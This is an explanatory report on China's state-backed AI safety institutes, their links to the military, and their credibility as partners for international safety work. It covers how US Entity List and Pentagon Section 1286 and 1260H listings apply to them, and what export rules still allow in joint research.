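# National-security ties of Chinese state AI institutes and their credibility as international safety partners

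## The institutes and what partnership with them means

Much of China's research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence takes place in institutes founded, funded or supervised by a city, a province or a central ministry. AI safety here means preventing powerful AI systems from causing grave harm, either through misuse, such as making a biological weapon, or by escaping human control. Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models for these dangers, and other countries followed. When these government institutes, or Western universities and foundations, look for a counterpart in China, they mostly find state-backed bodies, some of which have documented links to the Chinese military. Governments disagree about how to respond. Singapore has tested models with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, while the United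 States has restricted exports to it since March 2025.

### The institutes

The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, in Chinese Zhiyuan), which seems to have grown out of a plan they announced jointly. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) surveyed government-linked bodies in China whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. They think BAAI matters more to safety as a convener than as a laboratory. Its annual conference held a forum on AI safety in 2023 and 2024. BAAI also co-hosted a round of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements about catastrophic risk. It also builds large models and runs FlagEval, a platform for testing them.

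Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city unveiled in 2020 and funds, has the strongest technical record of the group. (The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute is a different body.) According to *Profile*, a short note from MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, state-backed laboratories of this kind are frontrunners in advanced AI in China, whereas in America large companies are. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that holds meetings and publishes on AI safety, released a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, with test results for Chinese and foreign ones. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls this a significant step in a field that remains far less mature in China than in Britain or America. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, formerly of IBM, has also chaired the AI safety working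 group of TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards, since March 2026.

The provincial government of Zhejiang founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017 to work on intelligent computing. The lab's visible involvement in AI safety is largely through its director, Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Wang signed a declaration in 2024 urging cooperation on AI risks, and that the UN General Assembly approved him in February 2026 as one of two Chinese members of its forty-member scientific panel on AI. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so Wang's seat does not commit the lab to anything.

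The city of Shenzhen and Guangdong province back Peng Cheng Laboratory, which supplies computing power to other researchers. In 2021 its director, Gao Wen, BAAI's dean and others wrote one of the most detailed Chinese papers on how very capable systems might escape human control. In July 2024 Gao took part in a safety forum that Concordia AI held in Shanghai, alongside the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. But the laboratory is also a cyber range, where people practise attacking and defending computer networks, and it formally collaborates with the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army. Elmgren and Guest consider it less suitable as a partner because of its military links.

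The Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded in 1949, is China's national academy and answers to the State Council, the country's cabinet. It runs about a hundred research institutes, funded mainly by the central government. Its best-known figure in AI safety is Zeng Yi, a professor at its Institute of Automation, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a municipal body that appears to test Chinese models, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The academy is too large to have a single safety programme or a single level of risk, and a foreign partner deals with one of its institutes or one professor.

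Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, has two policy centres. Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, heads the Institute for AI International Governance. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy, whose dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution in Washington had reached its tenth round by July 2024. The university also has technical groups, including the institute of Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner and a convener of the International Dialogues.

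The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has tested AI products since 2018, and by March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations. It also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

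Most of these bodies belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* quotes the association's website, which describes its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with safety institutes abroad. As of October 2025, CnAISDA had government backing but no staff or budget of its own, so anyone who wants to run an experiment with it has to work with one of its members.

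### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian research and industry to modernise the armed forces, and of putting military technology to civilian use. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party created a commission, chaired by Xi, to steer it. The means are fairly ordinary: universities and companies take on defence projects, civilian and military bodies share laboratories and equipment, and public agencies help turn inventions from one side into products for the other. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a CnAISDA member and another body under the industry ministry, does this last kind of work. It has an arm that serves the military industry and, as Singer and colleagues note, describes part of its work as the incubation and conversion of military-civilian innovation.

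American universities also take defence money, so mixing civilian and military work is not unique to China. But the Chinese state wants to remove the barrier between the two sectors, and outsiders have fewer ways to find out what passes between them. A foreign partner can therefore learn little from an institute's civilian charter. AI makes this worse because much of the work is not specifically military or civilian. A researcher who measures whether a model can find flaws in software learns something about both protecting networks and breaking into them.

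The military-civil fusion policy is nevertheless weak evidence about any particular institute. It is a reason to expect that useful civilian results may reach the armed forces, but it does not show whether a given laboratory has ever done defence work. Peng Cheng Laboratory has collaborated with a military university, but it would be a mistake to infer that a policy centre at Tsinghua has done the same just because both operate under the policy. Nor does the absence of a known contract prove that none exists.

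### What passes between the parties

"Engagement" covers three activities that carry very different things across the border.

In a dialogue, the parties exchange views about what they fear, which risks they rank highest, and what their governments might accept. Officials may do this themselves, or non-officials may do it in the hope of informing them, which diplomats call Track II. Dialogue requires little sharing of technical knowledge, but sometimes there is too little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Even so, Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits those talks with an agreement later that year on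 keeping human control over nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to open a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Channels for warning each other of an AI accident also count as dialogue, since they carry messages.

Joint research transfers more knowledge. Collaborators share drafts, code, data and sometimes computing power, and they pick up unwritten knowledge from each other about which methods work and which fail. The published paper contains only part of this, so a rule based only on publications will miss some of what a partner learns, such as what a visiting researcher picks up during a year in a laboratory.

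Evaluation exchange means sharing tests of dangerous capabilities or behaviour, sharing their results, or running the tests together. Its sensitivity depends on what is shared. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the UK institute's test software, for its 2025 evaluations, which required no exchange because Inspect is openly available. Sharing the questions in a private test of weapons knowledge, or a detailed account of how a particular model's safeguards failed, would be much more sensitive. Chinese interest in evaluation exchange is explicit. At the first meeting of his TC260 group, in March 2026, Zhou Bowen called for exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results. Two months later, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, along with joint or parallel exercises in which each side works through an imagined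 AI crisis. She thought a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic.

### Four questions about credibility

An institute is a credible partner if it does real safety work, its people can speak candidly, they can reach decision-makers, and partners can trust it with what they share. An institute may meet some of these conditions but not others.

A partner learns more from what an institute has tested and published than from the headings of its framework. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security, and officials often use it with political control in mind. In 2024, BAAI's FlagEval checked whether a model would slander the Communist Party. It also checked whether a model would write code for a cyberattack, which any Western institute would recognise as a safety test, but it had no test of whether a model could escape human control. China Media Project's *How China Sees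 AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies. That is a fair warning about shared vocabulary, but it does not apply to the tests that both sides would accept. A framework can also cover more than an institute actually tests. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks on the new list. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* records that, a few months before CAICT's update, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it judged the near-term likelihood small.

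The evidence on candour is mixed. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024, Andrew Yao told the audience that unless people act, "we are going to be eliminated", so a scientist can voice the gravest fears about AI at an official event in China. Frankness is harder when it would embarrass a Chinese company or ministry. CAICT has generally published its evaluation results without naming the models, which spares the developers. Politics could explain this, but so could a wish to keep developers returning for more tests. China Media Project holds that the Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain what individual scientists and firms can do. If so, a foreign partner should expect more openness about hypothetical systems than about an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

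Reach means having access to leaders and having someone in the system who can act on what they hear. Several people at these institutes have access. Gao Wen briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI in 2018, and Xue Lan advises the State Council. The capacity to act is less certain. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-through, the endorsement of two presidents yields "a channel rather than a process". This applies to Washington as much as to Beijing.

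Trust depends on what the partner shares and who else can obtain it. Foreign colleagues can often judge a Chinese scientist's sincerity, but sincerity is not enough, because a ministry or a military partner may have a claim on the laboratory's results whatever the scientist wants. This is hardly a concern for material that is already public.

These questions matter to different degrees in the three forms of engagement. A dialogue with someone who has no safety laboratory can still be worth holding if that person is frank and a minister listens to them. For joint research, the quality of the work and the handling of results matter more than political access. An evaluation exchange may need all four, because a result is useful only if the test was sound and the report honest, someone with authority has to act on it, and the test itself may be dangerous in the wrong hands.

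### Reach and risk

The ties that give an institute influence are often the same ties that make it a security risk. Elmgren and Guest limited their search to bodies within the Chinese government or close to it, partly because such bodies are more likely to influence policy. The state can also obtain whatever a foreigner provides more easily from these bodies than from others.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the extreme case in Elmgren and Guest's survey, because no other body combines so much power over the release of models with so strong a reason to avoid working with it. Companies need the agency's review before they can offer generative AI to the public, so if China ever kept a model off the market on safety grounds, the agency would probably make that decision. It is also the country's main online censor, and Elmgren and Guest judge it an undesirable counterpart for that reason,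 especially where engagement would spread technology with military or repressive uses.

However, greater reach does not always bring greater risk. Xue Lan has access through advisory posts and Fu Ying through her diplomatic career, and talking with either need not involve sharing code or test data. Peng Cheng's role as a cyber range adds a great deal of risk without obviously giving it more influence over how China regulates AI. The form of engagement matters as much as the choice of institute. A government might sensibly agree with a ministry body on how to report an AI accident but refuse to share its questions about making pathogens with that body.

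## What US government lists say about the institutes

The United States has made the best-known official accusations against China's AI institutes by listing some of them as security risks. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List of foreign parties that cannot be sent US-controlled items without a licence. The Pentagon keeps two more lists. Researchers on its grants may not collaborate with the foreign research institutions on the Section 1286 list, and the Section 1260H list covers "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Both lists are named after the sections of the defence laws that created them.

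Officials designed these lists to restrict trade and research, so each entry gives little more than a name and a sentence or two of explanation. The lists also have different aims. Silverado, an American policy group, groups the Section 1260H list with those that target Chinese industry's support for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the Entity List and the Section 1286 list with measures that serve broader foreign-policy goals.

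### How the Entity List works

A committee of officials decides which names go on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members come from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the rule that listed BAAI, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that an entity has been, is, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add an entity by majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote.

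That is a fairly low standard. American courts use the same phrase about articulable facts for the suspicion a police officer needs to stop and question someone, which is well short of what a conviction requires. The committee can also list a body for what it might do later. Listing requires only a majority vote, so a department that thinks the case is too weak can be outvoted. The published rules do not record how each department voted.

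Because removal requires unanimity, one department can keep a body on the list even if the other four have come to think the listing was a mistake. The original decision to list a body is therefore better evidence than its presence on the list years later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the list for Commerce, can legally add names without prior notice or public comment. BAAI's listing took effect on 25 March 2025, three days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A listed body can apply for removal, but it has to persuade every department involved.

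An organisation can be on the Entity List without having any link to the PLA. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a rule of 6 January that year, added a Burmese telecoms company for surveillance services that helped Burma's military regime track down individuals. The official online text of the list, eCFR's *Control Policy*, gives each entry's name, aliases, addresses, licence terms and a reference to the rule that added it. Readers have to look up that rule to find the reason for the listing.

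### BAAI's listing and its reply

The Commerce Department listed BAAI and a company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, with the same explanation for both. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said they had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation. Specifically, it said they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". The Bureau named no model, chip, contract, date or military customer, and it released no documents.

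The point about acquiring American items is not very informative by itself. Any Chinese institute that trained large models in those years wanted American chips, and BAAI's purchases would have looked much like those of a purely civilian laboratory. The purpose matters, but "for defense purposes" could mean several things. BAAI might have built a system to order for the PLA, taken a defence grant for general research, or supplied a model that a defence company then adapted. A foreign partner would find the first much more worrying than the second, but the rule doesn't show which of these the committee meant.

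It is also unclear how much of the accusation applies to BAAI. The Bureau did not separate the work of the two bodies, so BAAI may have developed the models and the company the chips. Both are listed on the third floor of the same building on Zhongguancun East Road in Beijing, in units B201D-1 and B201C-1. The shared address suggests a connection and may explain why the committee treated them as a pair, but it is not evidence of defence work.

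The Bureau gave more detail about other listings in the same rule. It listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese cloud computing company, for contributing to their parent's supercomputers for military use. It listed four other companies partly because they had provided manufacturing capacity to Sugon, a server maker that had been on the list since 2019 for building supercomputers used by the military. Because the Bureau named whom these companies allegedly helped, readers can look for public evidence of it, which they can't do with the explanation for BAAI.

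BAAI objected at once. MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025) reports that BAAI described itself as a private non-profit research institution and called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis". Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025), published in the state-run China Daily, reports that BAAI's statement stressed that its research is open to the public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety. BAAI also said that it had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and that its models had more than 600 million downloads.

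None of this really answers the accusation. An institute can publish 200 models and build another for a military client, and anyone, including the PLA, can download an open one. "Private" may accurately describe BAAI's legal form, but its money comes largely from the state. Still, BAAI could hardly have given a better answer, because Commerce had made no specific claim, such as naming a contract, that it might have been able to disprove. An institute cannot prove that it has never done defence work for anyone. Only records from a source independent of both BAAI and Commerce could settle the matter.

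### Zhipu, Peng Cheng and the Academy's institutes

Commerce listed Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer of large models, and nine related companies two months before it listed BAAI. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that the ten companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". This is vaguer than its explanation for listing BAAI. Read literally, it could cover almost any good AI research that the armed forces might one day use, which under military-civil fusion is a great deal of research. The accusation against BAAI is narrower and, if true, more damaging, because it concerns what BAAI and its neighbour have already made and why they made it. Commerce also treated BAAI more harshly by extending the licence requirement to certain foreign-made items, which it did not do for Zhipu. The Biden administration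 listed Zhipu and the Trump administration listed BAAI, so suspicion of Chinese AI developers is not limited to one party.

Peng Cheng Laboratory went on the list on 6 January 2025, along with two optics institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a laboratory in Guangdong and three companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the seven had sought American items for military modernisation and had ties to activities including developing hypersonic weapons, modelling vehicles in hypersonic flight, using software to model weapons and the damage they do, and supporting military-civil fusion in other ways. It did not say which of the seven had done what. Peng Cheng has the computers for such modelling, but it would be wrong to report that the American government has accused it of working on hypersonic weapons. The accusation against it might be only that it was "otherwise supporting"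 military-civil fusion.

The Bureau was more specific about Chengdu RML Technology, writing in the same rule that the company had supplied the PLA with precision-guided missiles and satellite communication systems. It may have been vaguer about Peng Cheng to protect its sources, or because it had less evidence. Peng Cheng's listing is still easier to believe than BAAI's, because Peng Cheng has a publicly known formal collaboration with the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015.

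The Commerce Department lists institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences individually. *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule from May of that year, named several, including the Institute of Physics and a quantum information laboratory. Commerce added the two optics institutes in January 2025 and a materials technology institute in Ningbo that March. An entry for an optics institute in Changchun is no evidence about Zeng Yi's group at the Institute of Automation in Beijing, which works in a different field under a different director.

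### The Section 1286 list

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, released the current Section 1286 list on 23 July 2026. It contains 130 institutions, of which 88 are Chinese, 33 Russian and nine Iranian. Well over a third of the Chinese entries are armed forces academies, such as the Air Force Harbin Flight Academy and the Rocket Force Engineering University, which foreign scientists are unlikely to mistake for civilian partners. The other Chinese entries are mostly universities, defence laboratories on university campuses, and research institutes.

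In its announcement, the Department of War gave the same reason for listing all 130 institutions, writing that it had confirmed they engage in activities that make misappropriation of research funded by the US government more likely. The department confirmed only this higher likelihood, so although "confirmed" sounds stronger than Commerce's "reasonable cause to believe", an institution could presumably qualify through its military partners without having stolen anything. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* gives each institution's country and its name in English and its own language. The heading refers to "specified characteristics", but the department does not say which of them each institution has, publish any evidence, or describe a vote. It commits to updating the list at least once a year.

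The list now extends well beyond its military core. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and security risks, dates the spread to civilian universities to 2025. In July 2026 the department added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's best. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) describes this as extending the restrictions beyond institutions with military links. Kharon's researchers disagree, connecting all three of the newly listed civilian universities to military modernisation, in fields from hypersonic weapons to advanced semiconductors. Both could be right, because the list names whole universities, and a large civilian university can have a few laboratories that do defence work and hundreds that do not.

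According to Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. move to sanction Chinese research institutions* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security and weaponizing scientific cooperation. Like BAAI's reply, the protest did not discuss what any institution had done, as there were again no specific allegations to address.

Two entries bear directly on AI safety. The first covers the Chinese Academy of Sciences "and select affiliates" and names ten, including the Institute of Computing Technology and the Shenyang Institute of Automation. Zeng Yi's Institute of Automation in Beijing, which is separate from the Shenyang institute, is not among the ten. The entry may still cover it. Listing the Academy itself suggests that all its institutes are included, but then there would have been little reason to select ten. A university lawyer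 would probably be cautious and treat the Beijing institute as listed.

The other is Fu Ying's policy centre at Tsinghua University, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* shows that the Pentagon added it on 24 June 2025, along with 17 other Chinese institutions. The Pentagon's stated reason for the whole list fits CISS poorly. People there study security policy and talk to foreign experts, and it is hard to see what Pentagon-funded research they would misappropriate. The department has not explained its decision, but it may have been concerned about the centre's contacts in the Chinese state, or may know something that is not public. Tsinghua University as a whole is not on the list, nor is its other policy centre, which Xue Lan heads.

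BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng Laboratory are not on the Section 1286 list. The list does include the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, a separate institution with a name similar to BAAI's.

### The list of Chinese military companies

The Section 1260H list is the least informative about research institutes, since it concerns companies that operate in the United States. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) counts nearly 200 entities in the 8 June 2026 version. In its statement, the House Select Committee on China named only companies as the main additions, including Alibaba and Baidu.

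The Pentagon's criteria show how easily a Chinese body can acquire an official "military" label. The Pentagon can list a company that the PLA owns or controls. It can also list one as a contributor to military-civil fusion for receiving help under certain government programmes, being affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, or having premises in a zone for military-civil fusion enterprises. A company can therefore get the same label for having premises in such a zone as for supplying missiles. CAICT is a think tank inside that ministry, so it plainly has the affiliation. If it were a company with American business, that tie alone might be enough to list it, whatever its own work was.

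People sometimes extend such labels from a listed organisation to others connected with it. Wang Jian, who directs Zhejiang Lab, founded the cloud business of Alibaba, which the US government now lists as a Chinese military company. That listing does not show that Zhejiang Lab does defence work, or even that Alibaba's cloud business does.

### The institutes and their listings

The table sets the main institutes against the two lists that can include research bodies.

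| Institute | Entity List | Section 1286 list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Listed 25 March 2025 | Absent |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Listed 6 January 2025 | Absent |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Several institutes, each with its own entry | Present, with ten named affiliates |
| CISS at Tsinghua | Unconfirmed | Present since June 2025 |
| Tsinghua University | Unconfirmed | Absent, apart from CISS |
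| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unconfirmed | Absent |
| Zhejiang Lab | Unconfirmed | Absent |
| CAICT | Unconfirmed | Absent |

"Unconfirmed" means that an institute may or may not be listed. A partner of such an institute should search the current Entity List by name, alias and address before relying on its status. Peng Cheng's entry, for example, has five aliases and an address in Harbin, at the other end of the country from its headquarters.

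The Academy is the only institute in the table confirmed to be on both lists. That may seem odd, because the Pentagon has a seat on the committee that listed BAAI and Peng Cheng and could have added both to its own list. It may have thought that they did not meet the terms of the Section 1286 law, or it may not have acted yet. Another possibility is that its representative voted against one of the listings, though nothing public suggests this.

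### How politics shapes the lists

A committee vote puts a body on the Entity List only if Commerce then publishes a rule, and since late 2025 Commerce has been reluctant to do so. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the committee had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list the year before, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, but that the administration had not listed them because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report and notes that a senior State Department official accused DeepSeek in 2025 of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Anyone who consulted only the list would not have known that officials had already approved DeepSeek's listing.

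*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (Qi, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, gives further details. One source told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, had been trying since the end of 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. AI model developers were among the companies awaiting listing. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that the United States had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The Bureau did not answer Reuters's questions directly but said it uses many tools, including the Entity List.

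Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) notes that Reuters cited two unnamed people for the story's central claim. But the gap in additions is public record and fits what they described. The reports are about companies, and nothing in them shows that any of the safety institutes was among those waiting.

Commerce listed BAAI in March 2025, about seven months before the additions stopped. If the committee had reached the same view of another laboratory a year later, that laboratory would probably still be off the list. A difference in status between BAAI and another institute may therefore reflect only when officials took up each case.

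The US government also removes organizations from the Entity List for foreign-policy reasons. In the same January 2025 rule that listed Zhipu, the committee removed three Indian nuclear bodies, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center. It had reviewed information submitted in the case, but its published reasons concerned energy cooperation and the partnership with India. It did not announce that the three had stopped the activities that had put them on the list. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, then the under secretary, openly described the list as a powerful tool to "shape behavior" and spoke of incentives for those who work with the United States.

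Politics has also affected the Pentagon's lists. In February 2026 the department published a new Section 1260H list and withdrew it within an hour. Many of the same companies appeared on the list it finally issued in June, the month Reuters reported Commerce's restraint. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong were listed in July. The wish to avoid friction with Beijing therefore held back Commerce's list much more than the other two, and treating all three as a single measure would give a confused picture.

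In Congress, by contrast, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked the Pentagon in October 2026 to greatly expand the Section 1286 list. AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026) reported that he requested the addition of 58 universities and 62 laboratories. The committee's release, *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026), also lists 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 22 programmes for recruiting scientists, which brings the total to 156 nominations, 134 of them research bodies. Moolenaar also wanted the list to include the China Scholarship Council, which pays for Chinese students to study abroad.

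His letter describes the kinds of evidence behind the nominations, including military research and procurement, formal agreements with defence bodies, and supervision by the state agency for defence science and industry. The Pentagon does not do this for its listings. The committee calls the 14 Academy institutes core defence partners. The release groups the nominees by type and leaves the supporting detail to an annex. Any AI safety institute among the nominees is most likely to be one of the 14 institutes or 62 laboratories. It is not established that Zhejiang Lab, Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Institute of Automation is in the annex, but anyone who works with them has good reason to check it.

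A nomination is only a request from a politician who has campaigned for tighter rules. The Pentagon can accept, reject or ignore it. The evidence in the annex may be good, and outsiders should be able to check some of it, but they should judge it as they would any other advocate's dossier.

### What a listing proves

A listing shows that officials with access to intelligence thought an organization was a risk and were willing to act on it. Their judgment deserves some weight because the members of the Entity List committee see material that outsiders do not. They also come from departments with different interests, some of which would rather promote exports or keep diplomatic channels open. It would be rash to assume that they invented the claim about BAAI.

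How much weight the US government lists deserve depends on how often they are wrong, and nobody outside the government can work that out. The evidence is secret, an organization gets no hearing before it is listed, and one department can block a correction, so a mistaken listing would look much the same from outside as a sound one.

BAAI's listing makes it more likely that BAAI has done some work for defence customers. It does not show the nature or scale of any such work, or whether anyone connected with safety research took part. Peng Cheng's listing mostly strengthens a suspicion that public facts already support. The CISS listing is the weakest evidence of these, because the Pentagon has published nothing specific about the centre and its general explanation does not fit that kind of body. None of the listings is evidence about the quality of an institute's safety research.

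An institute's absence from a US government list is weaker evidence than its presence on one. Fudan was not on the Section 1286 list until July 2026, though its laboratories were presumably doing much the same work the month before. The Pentagon does not treat absence from that list as clearance. According to the Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026), the Pentagon's grants for fundamental research now prohibit collaboration with a body on any of the government's restricted lists, which would cover BAAI and Peng Cheng. The Pentagon also warns researchers about individuals affiliated with a listed institution, so a scientist at an unlisted laboratory who holds a second post at Fudan can still be a problem.

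A famous institute's absence from a list is probably a little more informative than an obscure one's. American officials have certainly heard of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the Pentagon left it off a list to which it had just added two universities in the same city. Officials may have examined the laboratory and found too little to justify listing it. They may equally have been looking for threats to Pentagon-funded research and found that the laboratory had no access to any.

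## What the listings forbid and what they leave lawful

An Entity List entry limits what a foreign body may receive from the United States. It does not forbid contact with that body, nor does it freeze the body's money as American financial sanctions do. A professor needs no licence to discuss AI risk on a panel with BAAI's director, but she has to be careful about giving BAAI chips, software or non-public technical knowledge. The Pentagon's Section 1286 list restricts grant money, not exports, so it matters to researchers who have or seek Pentagon funding.

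### How an Entity List entry works

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations apply to nearly all goods, software and technical information that are in the United States or come from it. Most of these are harmless enough to export to China without a licence. But the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to send BAAI any item subject to the regulations, so a university would have to apply for one to give BAAI an ordinary laptop. Most of the exceptions that let exporters skip the application do not apply to a listed body.

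Officials review licence applications for BAAI under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In the same rule, the Bureau applied a stricter "policy of denial" to Inspur's subsidiaries. A licence to share safety tests with BAAI is therefore possible in principle, but it would be unwise to plan a project around getting one.

BAAI's entry is also marked with footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to some items made outside the United States. These are mainly chips, computers and related equipment that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or tools. A Singaporean laboratory could need an American licence to give BAAI an AI chip made in Taiwan. It would generally not need one to share test code it wrote in Singapore without controlled American material, so joint testing of the kind Singapore has done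 with BAAI need not breach American law.

### Published information and fundamental research

With a few exceptions, mainly for encryption software, the regulations do not cover information and software that anyone can obtain freely. BAAI can therefore lawfully obtain journal articles, public code and openly downloadable models, like anyone else. The regulations also do not cover drafts that authors intend to publish, so authors may send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors, reviewers and conference organisers before it appears.

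This is why joint papers with a listed institute are lawful under the export rules. *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (Hu 2026), a commentary in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, argues that the Entity List gives Washington no authority over them. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is right about the export rules. It does not extend to everything collaborators might share with each other while working on a paper.

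Much of that other material is also free of export controls if it comes from fundamental research. The Department of War (2026) still uses the definition of such research from a 1985 presidential directive, which covers basic and applied research at universities and laboratories whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The export rules do not control technology and software that arise from this research, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. But controlled material that someone brings into the project stays controlled. For example, if a company lends a university an unpublished model for an academic project, the model remains under the export rules.

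The publication condition causes a problem for safety testing. A test of dangerous capabilities is often most useful while its questions are private, because a developer can train a model on questions it has seen. But the exclusion covers only work that a group intends to publish, so it does not cover questions the group plans to keep private.

The rules also apply inside the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on an American campus counts as an export to that person's country. This seldom matters when a visiting student from China sees ordinary unpublished code, because that code could be sent to China without a licence. But if the visitor works for BAAI, the university may in effect be giving the code to BAAI, so it should take legal advice first.

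### Model weights and majority-owned affiliates

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule that included a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Few academic groups have such weights. Unpublished weights of any size are still subject to the general rules, so sending them to BAAI requires a licence. A group with weights to send anywhere in China should also check for newer controls.

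In September 2025, Commerce also extended the restrictions to any foreign company of which listed parties own at least half, directly or indirectly, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Commerce suspended the rule that November as part of a trade deal with China. The restrictions now reach only the listed bodies themselves and units that are not legally separate from them, such as branches, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. If Commerce lets the rule return after that, a company that BAAI half owns would fall under BAAI's restrictions without its own entry.

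### The Pentagon's funding ban

According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the defence act for fiscal 2025 introduced the ban on Pentagon-funded work with Section 1286 institutions. The Pentagon has applied it since fiscal 2026. It may not fund a university to do fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution or using that institution's equipment. Commerce's export rules, by contrast, do not restrict fundamental research.

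An American university that accepts a Pentagon grant does not thereby bar its whole staff from working with Shanghai Jiao Tong. The Department of War's introduction to the list is easy to misread on this point, because it extends the ban to "all employees of such institutions" shortly after mentioning the universities that receive the money. The department's decision matrix, a guide for officials who review grant proposals, makes clear that the phrase refers to employees of the listed institutions.

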